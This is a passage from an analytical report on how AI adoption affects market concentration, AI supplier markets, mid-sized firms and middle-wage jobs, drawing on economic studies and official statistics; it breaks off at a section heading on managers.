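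AI jobs became more than seven times as common between 2010 and 2018. When one firm's share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than another's, its sales grew about 20 percent more and its staff about 18 percent more. The extra growth came two to three years after the investment, and the firms that invested had not been growing faster beforehand.

Babina and colleagues used firms' recruiting ties to universities as an instrumental variable to separate the effect of AI from their other plans for growth. Firms that had long recruited from universities strong in AI research found it easier to hire AI graduates once commercial demand took off around 2012, but those ties had arisen for other reasons. With this instrument, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment raised sales by 32 percent and staff by 33 percent. These estimates are too imprecise to differ significantly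 from the simpler ones.

Firms that invested in AI in the 2010s grew by offering more products. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment was associated with about 13 percent more trademarks and 23 percent more product patents. AI did not make these firms more efficient, as their costs rose in line with sales and their sales per worker stayed the same. Their employment grew about as fast as their sales, whereas the leading firms in the robot studies gained sales but little of their industry's employment. Designing a product is also a fixed cost, so scale may still have helped these firms.

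The gains were much larger among firms that were already large in 2010. Babina and colleagues attribute this to large firms having more of the data that AI needs. Across 275 industries, each extra standard deviation of growth in AI investment was associated with an additional rise of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points in the largest listed firm's share of sales and 120 to 180 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The lower figures control for industry size and wages, and are less statistically significant.

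Babina and colleagues repeated the test with Economic Census data for 2012 to 2017, which cover private firms as well as listed ones. The rise in the HHI was larger in these data, and the top four firms' share of sales also rose. Their measure of AI investment still came from listed companies, so this check is less reliable than it looks.

Total sales and employment grew faster in industries that invested more in AI, so the leaders probably did not grow mainly by taking customers from their rivals. Babina and colleagues warn that these industries may have differed from others in ways unrelated to AI, and they do not claim that AI caused the concentration. Firooz, Leduc and Liu report that Lu, Phillips and Yang found the same association between AI adoption and concentration in China.

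### The link disappears after 2018

Firooz, Leduc and Liu repeated the analysis in August 2026 with data up to 2025. They measured AI investment by the share of an industry's job advertisements that list AI skills. Nationally, this share rose from about 0.5 percent in 2010 to over 2.5 percent in 2025. They then related the change in this share within each industry to the change in concentration among its listed companies, controlling for the industry's broad sector and its initial sales, employment and wages.

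The main results cover 88 industries in the first period and 86 in the second, each with at least five listed companies. An appendix adds industries with fewer than five. Each figure in the table is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI job advertisements.

| Outcome | 2010–2018, main sample | 2019–2025, main sample | 2010–2018, all industries | 2019–2025, all industries |
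|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top firm's share of sales | +0.081 | +0.001 | +0.056 | −0.018 |
| HHI (logarithm) | +0.262 | +0.006 | +0.204 | −0.025 |
| Average markup (logarithm) | +0.052 | +0.042 | −0.002 | +0.035 |

In the first period, the top firm's share rose by an extra 8.1 percentage points. The HHI figure of 0.262 means an extra rise of about 30 percent, enough to take an industry from 2,000 points to 2,600. In the second period, the extra rise was 0.1 percentage points for the top firm and less than 1 percent for the HHI, and either could easily be due to chance.

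The near-zero estimate for the top firm in 2019–2025 is imprecise, and the true effect could be up to nearly 3 percentage points in either direction. That rules out anything like the earlier 8.1, but not an effect of the size that Babina and colleagues found. Their estimates are about a sixth to a quarter as large as the early one here, though the two studies used different industries and different measures of AI. The link has certainly weakened, but a modest one could remain.

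Markups, by contrast, grew faster after 2019 in industries where AI hiring rose more, and this holds in both samples. In the earlier period, the link is only marginally significant in the main sample and absent when all industries are included. Babina and colleagues also found no change in the markups of firms that invested in AI in those years.

Even the later result need not mean that AI has given firms more power over prices. Firooz, Leduc and Liu calculate markups from a firm's sales and the direct cost of the goods it sold, so a higher markup may only cover higher spending on software development, in line with Basu's caution about fixed costs. Alternatively, AI may help firms set prices. Firooz, Leduc and Liu cite Adams and colleagues, who found that large firms are more likely to use AI for pricing, and that its use is associated with faster growth and higher markups, especially at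 large firms.

### A rise and then a fall

Firooz, Leduc and Liu explain the changing link between AI and concentration with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. As in Hubmer and Restrepo's account of machines, this cost leads the most productive firms, which are also the largest, to adopt first. When AI gets cheaper, these firms produce at lower cost and win customers (the "AI-usage channel"), but some smaller firms also begin to use AI and win customers back (the "AI-adoption channel"). Concentration rises while few firms can afford AI, because the usage channel is stronger, and falls once many smaller firms can afford it and the adoption channel becomes stronger.

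The earlier break-even example shows how this works when the production line's fixed cost falls. A unit costs $10 to make by hand, or $6 plus a share of the yearly fixed cost to make on the line. Each firm uses the cheaper method.

| Yearly fixed cost | Cost per unit at 100,000 units a year | At 500,000 | At 1 million | Gap between smallest and largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $10 | $10 | $10 | None |
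| $1 million | $10 | $8 | $7 | $3.00 |
| $400,000 | $10 | $6.80 | $6.40 | $3.60 |
| $200,000 | $8 | $6.40 | $6.20 | $1.80 |
| $50,000 | $6.50 | $6.10 | $6.05 | $0.45 |

At $5 million, the line is too expensive for all three firms, so their unit costs are the same. At $1 million, the largest firm makes a unit for $3.00 less than the smallest. The gap is widest at $400,000, where the smallest firm would just break even with the line. At $50,000, the smallest firm makes a unit for $6.50 and the largest for $6.05, so the gap is only 45 cents. The mid-sized firm always adopts the line before the smallest one and never has higher unit costs. A falling fixed cost can therefore raise concentration and then lower it, but it gives no reason to expect mid-sized firms to do worse than small ones.

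In Firooz, Leduc and Liu's model, concentration (the share of sales held by the top 10 percent of firms) peaks when about 15 percent of firms use AI. About 18 percent of American firms already used it in the winter of 2025–26, so they conclude that concentration is likely to fall as AI spreads further. Concentration still rose and then fell when they let firms improve their AI with their own data, which they had expected might overturn the result because large firms collect more data.

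Markups can keep rising while concentration falls. If AI spreads because it becomes cheaper to run, costs drop for every firm that uses it, and the average markup rises throughout. If AI spreads because the fixed cost of adopting it drops, the average markup eventually falls along with concentration, because smaller firms with lower markups gain sales. Firooz, Leduc and Liu read the positive link between AI and markups since 2010 as a sign that lower running costs have been the main cause of adoption. That link is weak before 2019, so only the later years support this reading. They also calculate that a government subsidy of about 3 percent of AI users' revenue would maximise welfare. It would lower concentration while raising the average markup, so falling concentration does not prove that competition has become tougher.

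Which firms adopt a technology may also affect wages. According to the London Business School's *AI’s impact depends on which firms adopt it* (2025), the least productive firms in an industry pay the least and set a floor for wages at the others. When those firms automate, they become more productive, and both the floor and the labour share rise. When only the leading firms automate, they pull further ahead and keep more of their income as profit. If AI spreads as Firooz, Leduc and Liu predict, the labour share could recover in the later phase, though they do not model this.

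### An economy at the turning point

The forecast of falling concentration depends on where the United States stands relative to the peak, and in the calibrated model it is almost exactly at the peak. In that model, 15.2 percent of firms use AI, and concentration is highest when about 15 percent do. The fixed cost of adoption is 0.0289 in the model's units, and concentration is highest at a cost of about 0.03. A modest error in the calibration could move the peak to 20 or 30 percent adoption, in which case further adoption would raise concentration before lowering it.

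Some of the calibration rests on rough proxies. Firooz, Leduc and Liu measure the price of AI by the price of graphics chips, which they estimate, partly by extending an earlier trend, fell by a factor of 43 between 2010 and 2025. For the extra pay of workers with AI skills, they use the pay gap between university and high-school graduates. The adoption target comes from the Census survey, and other sources give very different rates, so a turning point of 15 percent means little without a common measure of adoption.

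The firms in the model are also much more alike than real ones. The 15.2 percent that use AI are the largest and most productive, and they employ about 34 percent of all workers. In the real economy, less than 1 percent of firms employ more than half of all workers. Because the model has no very large firms, it may understate how much the leaders gain from AI, and so how far adoption must spread before smaller firms can win back customers. The number of firms is also fixed, so no one can start a tiny company and no firm goes bankrupt.

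In the model, every firm above a certain level of productivity uses AI, none below it does, and all adopters pay the same price. In the surveys, AI use varies much less with firm size and is often light. If the adoption rate rises because more small firms buy one subscription each, their costs will hardly change, and the largest firms are unlikely to lose many customers.

The regressions have a different weakness, which is that job advertisements miss AI that firms buy from others, and buying has become much easier since the early 2010s. The measure may now record little investment at some of the heaviest users. This kind of error usually pushes an estimate towards zero, and the estimate did fall towards zero after 2018, so AI could still be linked to concentration even though the regressions no longer detect it.

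The search terms may also cause errors. Firooz, Leduc and Liu asked ChatGPT for words that signal skills in generative AI, and the list includes abbreviations with other meanings. PPO, for example, is a method for training AI models, but it is also a common type of American health insurance that employers mention in job advertisements. Unless the researchers removed such matches, some industries may appear to invest in AI because their advertisements mention health insurance.

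The data are also a poor test of the proposed cause. In the model, concentration falls because smaller firms adopt AI, but the concentration figures leave out most small firms. The later period starts in 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT's release, and includes the pandemic, which shifted sales between firms for reasons unrelated to AI. Splitting the data at the end of 2022 would show whether the link weakened before or after small firms could easily buy generative AI.

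Firooz, Leduc and Liu label their paper an incomplete draft, so its figures may change. Their finding that the early link weakened is better supported than the forecast of a fall, because it holds in both samples and for both measures of concentration.

### Firms that build AI and firms that buy it

In a review of the research, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) argues that different measures of AI can lead to different conclusions. Measures differ in whether they record who invents AI or who uses it, and in whether they include AI from suppliers or only work done inside the firm. Counting AI workers or AI job advertisements mostly identifies firms that build or adapt their own systems. The link between AI and concentration in the 2010s may therefore hold for those firms and not for firms that buy a finished product.

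*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a study from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), supports this distinction. It separates AI users from AI developers, and generative AI from older kinds. Firms that adopted older kinds of AI did not gain significantly more market power. Among developers, however, AI patents were associated with faster growth in markups, especially in information and communication technology, where firms sell AI. Sales were also more concentrated where AI innovation was more concentrated.

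The OECD study's evidence on generative AI is only descriptive, and it measures firms' exposure to the technology rather than their use of it. It suggests opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities, but it does not show that small firms have taken any sales from large ones.

Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026), in *Is it AI or data that drives firm market power?*, offer another reason why the effect on concentration could change direction. In their model, firms use computing power to learn from raw data. A firm with too little computing power for its data suffers from information overload, and collecting more data makes it worse off. Cheaper computing therefore helps firms that have a lot of data. Access to data that someone else has already processed has the opposite effect, because a firm then needs less computing power of its own.

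If computing becomes cheaper, a supermarket chain with 50 million till receipts can find patterns in them that it could not afford to look for before, while a corner shop with 50,000 has too few for the saving to matter. But a ready-made language model can write the shop's advertisements or explain a supplier's contract without any receipts. The chain benefits less from this because it already employs people to do such work.

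Mihet and colleagues tested the model on data from 2000 to 2023, using two events outside individual firms' control. In 2006, Amazon Web Services made computing cheaper by starting to rent it out, and concentration rose as data-rich firms pulled ahead. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made raw data easier to use after its introduction in 2017. Smaller firms that used little AI then gained, and concentration fell.

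The second result is surprisingly early. Most small firms had no direct use for transformers until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the data end a year later. Small firms may have benefited sooner from better search or translation software, but other changes after 2017 could also have helped them. The result for 2006 is easier to believe because firms could rent the new computing power immediately, although the financial crisis soon followed.

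Mihet and colleagues argue that concentration depends on which kind of AI improves, whereas in the model of Firooz, Leduc and Liu it depends on how many firms use AI. The two accounts lead to different predictions if computing becomes much cheaper while ready-made models stop improving. Firooz, Leduc and Liu would still expect concentration to fall, since more small firms could afford AI. Mihet and colleagues would expect it to rise, because the firms with the most data would gain most.

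### The companies that supply AI

An industry that uses AI can become less concentrated while the industry that supplies AI becomes more concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, recommends measuring concentration separately at each step, because customers who need chips cannot use data instead. A single figure for "the AI industry" would combine markets with very different structures.

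The markets for AI chips and cloud computing are highly concentrated. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from June 2026, reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. That share contributes 8,100 points to the HHI. The three largest cloud providers had 74 percent of the cloud market. Even if they were equally large, they would contribute about 1,825 points, which is above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

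Some published figures look far lower. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives an HHI equivalent to 540 points for computing and hardware, 360 for AI models and 260 for data. The researchers counted business relationships between companies instead of sales, so a contract worth billions counts the same as a small one. They expect revenue figures would show more concentration. The trend is more useful than the level because the method stayed the same throughout, and it shows concentration rising between December 2022 and June 2026.

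The cost of entry helps explain why few companies compete at this end of the supply chain. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Data centres also need electricity and grid connections, which take years to build. Companies that already own data centres can better withstand rising energy prices and shortages of parts.

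Competition between AI models is much livelier. The OECD tracks which models offer the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with at least one such model rose from two to eight, and a model typically held its position for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models from 22 to 453. The market is still an oligopoly, with a few firms making most of the sales.

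Accordingly, the price of using language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Customers do not necessarily spend less, because AI agents process far more text for each task than chatbots do. A task that cost $1 in early 2024 would cost about 20 cents at the new price, but about $2 if an agent processed ten times as much text to do it. A small firm now pays very little if it wants only a chatbot, but could face a substantial bill if it wants agents to run much of its business.

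Open models, which anyone can download and run, put pressure on prices because customers can switch to them if a developer charges too much. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) report a dramatic increase in the use of efficient open models since 2024, but they still regard computing power as the most significant bottleneck. A firm that downloads a free model usually runs it on rented chips, so open models weaken developers' hold on customers more than cloud providers'. The OECD adds that a company can give away a model to draw customers to its other products.

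If one supplier did gain control, the way it charged would affect the size of the firms that buy from it. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a supplier that can charge a usage fee for each unit of AI or an access fee that every customer pays once. Usage fees raise the cost of each product made with AI, while access fees discourage firms from entering the market, which reduces the number of products on offer. A monopolist usually charges both.

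An access fee favours large firms because it is a fixed cost. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a product from $10 to $6 a unit before the supplier's fees, and the customer has no other adoption costs.

| Supplier's fee | Cost per unit at 100,000 units a year | At 1 million units a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 a unit | $7 | $7 | None |
| $300,000 a year | $9 | $6.30 | $2.70 |
| $1 a unit and $250,000 a year | $9.50 | $7.25 | $2.25 |

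With a usage fee, the small firm has the same costs as the large one. An access fee brings back most of the advantage that large firms had when they built their own systems. If a regulator banned the access fee, the supplier in the example could raise the usage fee to almost $4 a unit and still keep both customers. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, too, a limit on one fee leads the supplier to raise the other, so they suggest that governments regulate both. They also warn of a "double harm" to workers whom AI replaces. These workers' real wages can fall when cheap AI arrives and again when its supplier raises prices.

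These results describe what a supplier with market power would do, but language models have so far become cheaper. The OECD brief identifies other ways suppliers could favour large customers or shut out rivals. A company that sells cloud computing, develops models and makes office software can bundle the three, which makes it expensive for customers to switch. A developer can also offer its most capable model only to selected customers, which the OECD expects to benefit large companies in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Small firms without access would then have weaker tools than their largest competitors, even if other models are cheap.

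Control of data could have a similar effect. Gans (2024), in *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews research on competition between AI suppliers and concludes that lasting market power will depend largely on whether firms can trade data. A hospital software company can challenge an established rival if it can buy the records it needs to train a specialised model. But if the companies that collected the records keep them, new developers may be unable to catch up even with plenty of money and computing power.

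New AI companies attract a great deal of venture capital, but *Competition in the age of AI* finds that large established companies often buy them. Each purchase removes a small firm and adds its sales to those of a much larger one. A successful AI start-up can therefore raise concentration, even if its early success suggested that small teams can compete.

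## Are mid-sized firms being squeezed? Statistics and company cases

A large firm may gain market share from mid-sized firms, small firms or other large firms. Concentration figures don't show which, so the claim that mid-sized firms are losing share needs separate evidence. Business writers made the claim before researchers had tested it, and most official statistics are still too old to test it properly.

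### The barbell argument

Appelo's *The Barbell Economy Is Reshaping Your Career* describes pressure on mid-sized firms from two sides. From below, a three-person marketing shop with AI tools can produce as much as a traditional 20-person agency, faster and at a lower price. From above, large companies are moving into markets they used to ignore. A global bank can now offer small businesses the tailored advice they used to get from a regional relationship manager. Software giants can also add an AI feature to a program customers already use, which is often enough to stop those customers from buying a better product elsewhere.

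Appelo expects firms that sell their employees' time to suffer most. Suppose an agency charges $100 an hour for a job that takes 100 hours. If AI cuts the job to 20 hours, the bill falls from $10,000 to $2,000, although the client gets the same result. The agency could switch to fixed prices, but if it has twenty employees, a rival with three can undercut it because it has fewer salaries to pay.

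This doesn't explain why the agency can't use the same tools. If its staff became as productive as the three-person shop's, they could do nearly seven times as much work, or the agency could shrink and match its rival's price. It loses only if something stops it from changing, such as old habits, long contracts or a shortage of new clients. Appelo makes an exception for what German business scholars call "Hidden Champions", mid-sized companies that dominate a narrow world market. A maker of valves for rocket fuel systems, for instance, has knowledge of physical processes that an AI model cannot learn from public text.

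Other commentators expect different outcomes. Joe Nellis, an economist who wrote about AI for the accounting network Baker Tilly in March 2026, expects large firms to win and small and medium-sized ones to struggle, because AI lowers marginal costs but raises fixed costs. Levine, in *Will AI Shrink Big Business' Advantages?*, expects large firms to lose their lead because their approvals and meetings slow AI down. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that mid-sized firms have the advantage because they can decide and act faster, while large corporations run many AI trials that never spread through the company.

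Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of "mid-sized". Appelo's example has 20 employees, while Fortune means companies with at least $50 million in revenue. None of the four writers gives data on how firms of different sizes have fared.

### American firms before generative AI

The table below gives each firm size class's share of private-sector jobs, using Census Bureau data for 1988 to 2001 and figures from *Major Industries by NAICs Codes* for 2006. It shows which size classes lost share in the computer age.

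| Employees in the firm | 1988 | 2001 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 20.9% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| 20–99 | 19.2% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| 100–499 | 14.5% | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| 500 or more | 45.5% | 50.1% | 49.8% |

The largest firms' share of jobs rose by 4.3 percentage points over these 18 years. The smallest firms lost 2.9 points and those with 20 to 99 employees lost 1.6, while the share of firms with 100 to 499 employees hardly changed. Jobs became more concentrated in the largest firms, but mid-sized firms lost less than the smallest.

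In 2022, US firms with 500 or more employees had 54.1 percent of jobs, according to the *2025 Small Business Profile* (2025) from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. The profile does not divide the remaining jobs by firm size, but it does give the number of firms in each size group. Between 2006 and 2022, the number of firms with 20 to 499 employees rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for smaller employers and 16 percent for larger ones. The number of businesses without employees nearly doubled, from 15.4 million in 1997 to 29.8 million in 2022, according to the Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026).

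These counts look a little like a barbell, with the slowest growth in the middle. The trend predates ChatGPT, so generative AI did not start it. The number of firms is also a poor guide to market share. Businesses without employees made up nearly three-quarters of all US firms in 1997 but accounted for only about 3 percent of sales.

In retail, the share of jobs at firms with at least 100 employees rose from 36 percent in 1978 to 62 percent in 2019, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics Trace Evolution of Job Growth, Employment at U.S. Firms* (2022). In manufacturing, by contrast, jobs shifted towards smaller firms. This would be expected if the largest manufacturers automated most, but they also moved production abroad, which could explain the shift too. The article's national figures, 41 percent in 1978 and 48 percent in 2019, are well below the 60 percent or more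 in the older Census table, so its trends are more useful than its levels.

*5 Myths About American Business, And The Truth CEOs Need To Know*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Executive, uses Census data to estimate that the share of business receipts going to firms with revenue between $10 million and $1 billion fell from about 31 percent in 2007 to 29 percent in 2022. These mid-sized firms added more than 5 million jobs over the same period, but large firms grew faster. Small firms lost over 3 million jobs, so the shift was again towards the top rather than towards both ends.

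Fixed dollar limits make the comparison less reliable, and the article does not mention adjusting for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 40 percent over those 15 years. If a firm's sales were $8 million in 2007 and only kept up with prices, they would have reached about $11 million in 2022, moving the firm from the small group to the middle one. A firm with $800 million would have moved from the middle group to the large one.

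### Europe and the United Kingdom

European statistics sort firms by headcount, so inflation doesn't move firms between groups. The 2022 figures come from CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, and the preliminary 2024 figures come from the Cyprus Mail's *Large enterprises dominate EU economy despite small number* (2025). The 2024 shares for large firms were calculated by subtracting the other two groups' shares from the total.

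| Employees in the firm | Jobs, 2022 | Jobs, 2024 | Turnover, 2022 | Turnover, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 49 | 48% | 48.5% | 31% | 31.5% |
| 50–249 | 15% | 15.2% | 18% | 17.2% |
| 250 or more | 37% | 36.3% | 51% | 51.3% |

Medium-sized firms' share of turnover fell, and both other groups gained. Polarisation would produce this pattern, but the change is tiny. Because the 2022 figures are rounded to whole percentages, the loss could be between 0.3 and 1.3 points. The number of medium-sized firms rose from 240,000 to 251,000, and they kept their share of jobs. That share was also 15 percent in the final 2023 data from Eurostat (2025), the EU's statistical office.

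According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Business population estimates for the UK and regions 2025* (2025), the number of medium-sized firms in the United Kingdom rose by 32 percent between 2010 and 2025, the same rate as large firms, while the number of small employers rose by 15 percent. The number of businesses without employees fell by 11 percent between the start of 2020 and the start of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, then rose by about 4 percent between the start of 2023 and the start of 2025. Over the latter period, the number of medium-sized firms grew from about 37,000 to 38,000. The figures for businesses without employees are less certain because the department estimates most of them from a survey.

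### How far the figures lag behind AI

The Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics would be the natural place to look for a dip among mid-sized firms, because they follow American firms by size from 1978. *2023 Business Dynamics Statistics Data Available* (Census Bureau, 2025) announced the 2023 edition in September 2025, and the Bureau was still citing 2023 figures the following May (Census Bureau, 2026). The Bureau sorts firms by their first-quarter employment, so the 2023 edition describes firms within about four months of ChatGPT's release.

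The European figures run to 2024, when about one firm in eight used AI, and the British figures run to the start of 2025. An early effect of AI would be hard to see in them. If AI had cut sales by a tenth at one in ten medium-sized European firms, the group's share of turnover would have fallen from 17.2 to about 17.0 percent, a change smaller than the rounding error in the 2022 figure.

These statistics still give a baseline for testing *The Headless Firm*, which predicts that firms will split up where knowledge goes out of date quickly, as in law and software, and grow where it is stable, as in manufacturing and logistics. In 2022, firms with fewer than 500 employees had 55.4 percent of US jobs in professional, scientific and technical services, 40.9 percent in manufacturing and 33.2 percent in transport and warehousing. If the prediction is right, their share should rise in professional,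 scientific and technical services and fall in the other two sectors.

### American job growth up to March 2026

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) provides more recent evidence, based on the payroll tax records that American employers file each quarter. It reports net job changes by firm size about seven months after each quarter ends. The table adds up these quarterly changes from the start of 2023, in thousands of jobs.

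| Period | 1–49 employees | 50–249 employees | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +515 | +553 | +622 |
| 2024 | −8 | +274 | +550 |
| 2025 | +71 | +88 | +203 |
| January–March 2026 | −67 | −5 | +255 |
| Total | +511 | +910 | +1,630 |

Mid-sized firms grew fastest, adding jobs equal to about 4 percent of their workforce, compared with about 2 percent at larger firms and 1.5 percent at smaller ones. There is also no sign of a wave of failures. Closures of mid-sized firms eliminated between 26,000 and 34,000 jobs in each of the last five quarters, about 0.1 percent of the group's employment.

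Mid-sized firms' advantage has faded, though. Since the start of 2025, large firms have grown by about 0.6 percent, mid-sized firms by 0.4 percent and small firms hardly at all. If the count starts one quarter later, mid-sized firms are slightly ahead of large ones, so the difference between them is too small to mean much. Small firms grew least in both cases, which does not fit a barbell pattern.

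The Bureau credits each new job to the size group in which the firm added it. When a firm grows from 240 to 260 employees, nine of the new jobs count towards the middle group and eleven towards the large one, but all 260 people now work for a large firm. The series therefore shows growth within each size group, not each group's share of employment. It also covers the whole private economy, so growth in hospitals or construction could hide a squeeze on marketing agencies.

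One recent measure, job openings, does show a dip at mid-sized workplaces. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings, hires, and separations levels and rates by establishment size class*, unfilled jobs at private workplaces with 50 to 249 employees fell by 22 percent between September 2025 and September 2026, from 2.05 million to 1.59 million. Openings rose in every other size class, including by 34 percent at workplaces with fewer than ten employees.

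The barbell argument predicts this pattern, but the figures are weak evidence for it. They are grouped by the size of the workplace, not the firm, and a supermarket with 150 employees may belong to one of the largest companies in the country. The September 2026 figures are also preliminary, and more than half of the fall came in a single month. The evidence will be stronger if the gap persists for several quarters and also appears in the firm-level data.

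### What company cases can and cannot show

Appelo's own example is a friend's mid-sized employer, which lost three clients to a one-person business. He names neither company and doesn't explain why the clients left. They may have wanted cheaper AI-powered work or followed someone they trusted.

Levine's example of a small operator is Scott Bell, a bankruptcy lawyer interviewed by the New York Times. He bought four small computers to run five AI agents, which read court notices, write to clients in Spanish and draft proposals. He has used some of the time saved to take longer lunches. A one-person firm can clearly do more with AI, but a mid-sized law firm loses nothing unless its small rivals use the extra time to win clients.

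Some tiny firms also reached very large audiences before generative AI. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in 2012, and WhatsApp had 55 when Facebook agreed to buy it two years later. Instagram rented servers from Amazon, so its headcount did not include the people who ran them. Because Facebook bought both companies, their success eventually added to the size of one of the industry's largest firms.

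Some large firms say AI lets them work with fewer people. Levine reports that the global law firm Baker McKenzie announced in February 2026 that it would cut up to 1,000 roles, and gave its growing use of AI as one reason. The cuts affected research, marketing and secretarial staff, not lawyers. The law firms Clifford Chance and Irwin Mitchell had made similar cuts a few months earlier.

Baker McKenzie's job cuts do not show that AI has replaced the work of the people it dismissed. A legal recruiter told the New York Law Journal that blaming AI lets a firm dismiss hundreds of people without looking cruel. Levine replies that, whatever the reason, the work must have become optional, but a firm can also move support work to a cheaper office, hand it to a contractor or leave it to the remaining staff. If AI did replace the work, Baker McKenzie may be able to charge less and win clients from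 mid-sized law firms.

Block, the American payments company, announced a much deeper cut in February 2026, from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI tools as the reason. But Block had more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022, when companies could raise money cheaply and online payments were booming. Higher interest rates would have put pressure on it to reverse some of that hiring even without AI. The cut also reduces Block's headcount without reducing its sales.

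Mergers can reduce the number of mid-sized firms even when those firms aren't losing business. In April 2025, the American accounting firms Baker Tilly and Moss Adams announced that they would merge, and the merger turned two "mid-tier" firms into a bigger one. The industry calls them mid-tier because they are smaller than the Big Four, but official statistics already count them as large because they have thousands of employees.

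Private equity (investment funds that buy stakes in companies to resell them later) explains part of this consolidation. The investment company TowerBrook backed the accounting firm EisnerAmper in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and private equity investors bought into Baker Tilly's American firm in 2024. Outside money lets retiring partners cash in their stakes and pays for acquisitions and technology, so the cost of AI may give mid-tier firms another reason to merge. To isolate the effect of AI costs, researchers would need to compare these firms with similar ones that had access to the same investors but less use for AI.

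No study has isolated the effect of AI on mid-sized firms. *AI as "Co-founder"* comes closest. It found that generative AI increased the entry of small firms in China and reduced the entry of large ones. It counts a firm as small if its registered capital is below 1 million renminbi (about $140,000), and the result also held at higher limits, including 2 million. But every firm above the limit counts as large, including many that are mid-sized by headcount, so the study cannot show whether the fall was among mid-sized firms or very large ones. It also covers only new firms, whereas Appelo's claim is mainly about established firms that lose their clients.

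## Have middle managers and middle-wage jobs lost ground?

Changes in firm size don't show whether middle managers and middle-wage jobs have lost ground, because a mid-sized firm can keep all its customers while it dismisses supervisors or stops hiring clerks. Computers reduced middle-wage employment, but AI affects a different set of occupations. Some firms now have fewer managers per employee, mostly for reasons that predate AI. The clearest recent losses are among young workers at the start of their careers, who are neither middle managers nor in middle-wage jobs.

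### Computers and middle-wage jobs

In the 2000s, economists noticed that employment was growing at the top and bottom of the wage distribution and shrinking in between. Goos and Manning described this job polarisation in Britain, and Autor, Katz and Kearney did so in the United States. The usual explanation is that automation took over routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down. These tasks include adding up invoices, filing records and repeating one movement on an assembly line. Bookkeepers, clerks and machine operators did much of this work and earned wages near the middle.

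Computers could not take over the work at either end of the wage scale. Managers and engineers have to deal with new problems, and faster access to information made them more productive. Cleaners and care workers need little formal training, but they have to see, move and respond to people in ways that programs could not copy. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) note in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* that research on this period found that technology replaced mid-skill tasks and raised demand for highly skilled workers, while low-skill service jobs grew.

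Average pay can rise while middle-wage jobs disappear. Suppose a town has 30 jobs that pay $90,000, 50 that pay $50,000 and 20 that pay $25,000, for an average of $57,000. If the town loses 14 of the middle jobs and gains 8 at the top and 6 at the bottom, the average rises to $58,700. Economists therefore have to count jobs at each wage level to detect the loss.

### Which jobs AI can do

Language models do not need explicit rules, so they can draft a contract or write a program, which older software could not. To compare occupations, researchers often use an index by Eloundou and colleagues, which records the tasks that an AI model could help someone finish in half the time or less:

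exposure = share of tasks that AI speeds up by itself + ½ × share that it speeds up with extra software

For example, say a job has 20 tasks, and AI could halve the time for 6 of them by itself and for another 8 with extra software. The 8 count half, so the job's exposure is (6 + 4) ÷ 20, or 0.5. The index measures what AI could do, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone has lost work.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses this index to sort occupations into five groups by exposure. The more exposed jobs tend to pay better, and graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed group. Construction workers have low exposure, while software developers have high exposure, but so do bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Computers had already taken over much of the work in those last three jobs. If AI replaced people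 in proportion to exposure, jobs would disappear from the middle and top of the wage distribution, while many low-paid manual jobs would survive.

So far there is little sign of job losses in total employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

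The table gives each broad occupational group's share of US jobs, in percent. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are annual averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupations | 2023 | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, professional and related | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.9 |
| Sales and office | 18.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Service | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.1 |
| All others, such as construction, production and transport | 21.3 | 21.3 | 20.6 |

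The October 2026 figures, also from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, cover a single month, so small differences may be seasonal. The best-paid group's share rose, while the other three groups' shares fell slightly, including that of the low-paid service group. Under job polarisation, the service group's share should have grown along with the professionals'.

Wage growth was similarly uneven, with middle-income households behind higher-income ones but ahead of lower-income ones. In Bank of America Institute data reported by Fortune (2026) in January, after-tax pay in December had grown by 3.0 percent for higher-income households, 1.5 percent for middle-income ones and 1.1 percent for lower-income ones.

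### What AI could take over from managers

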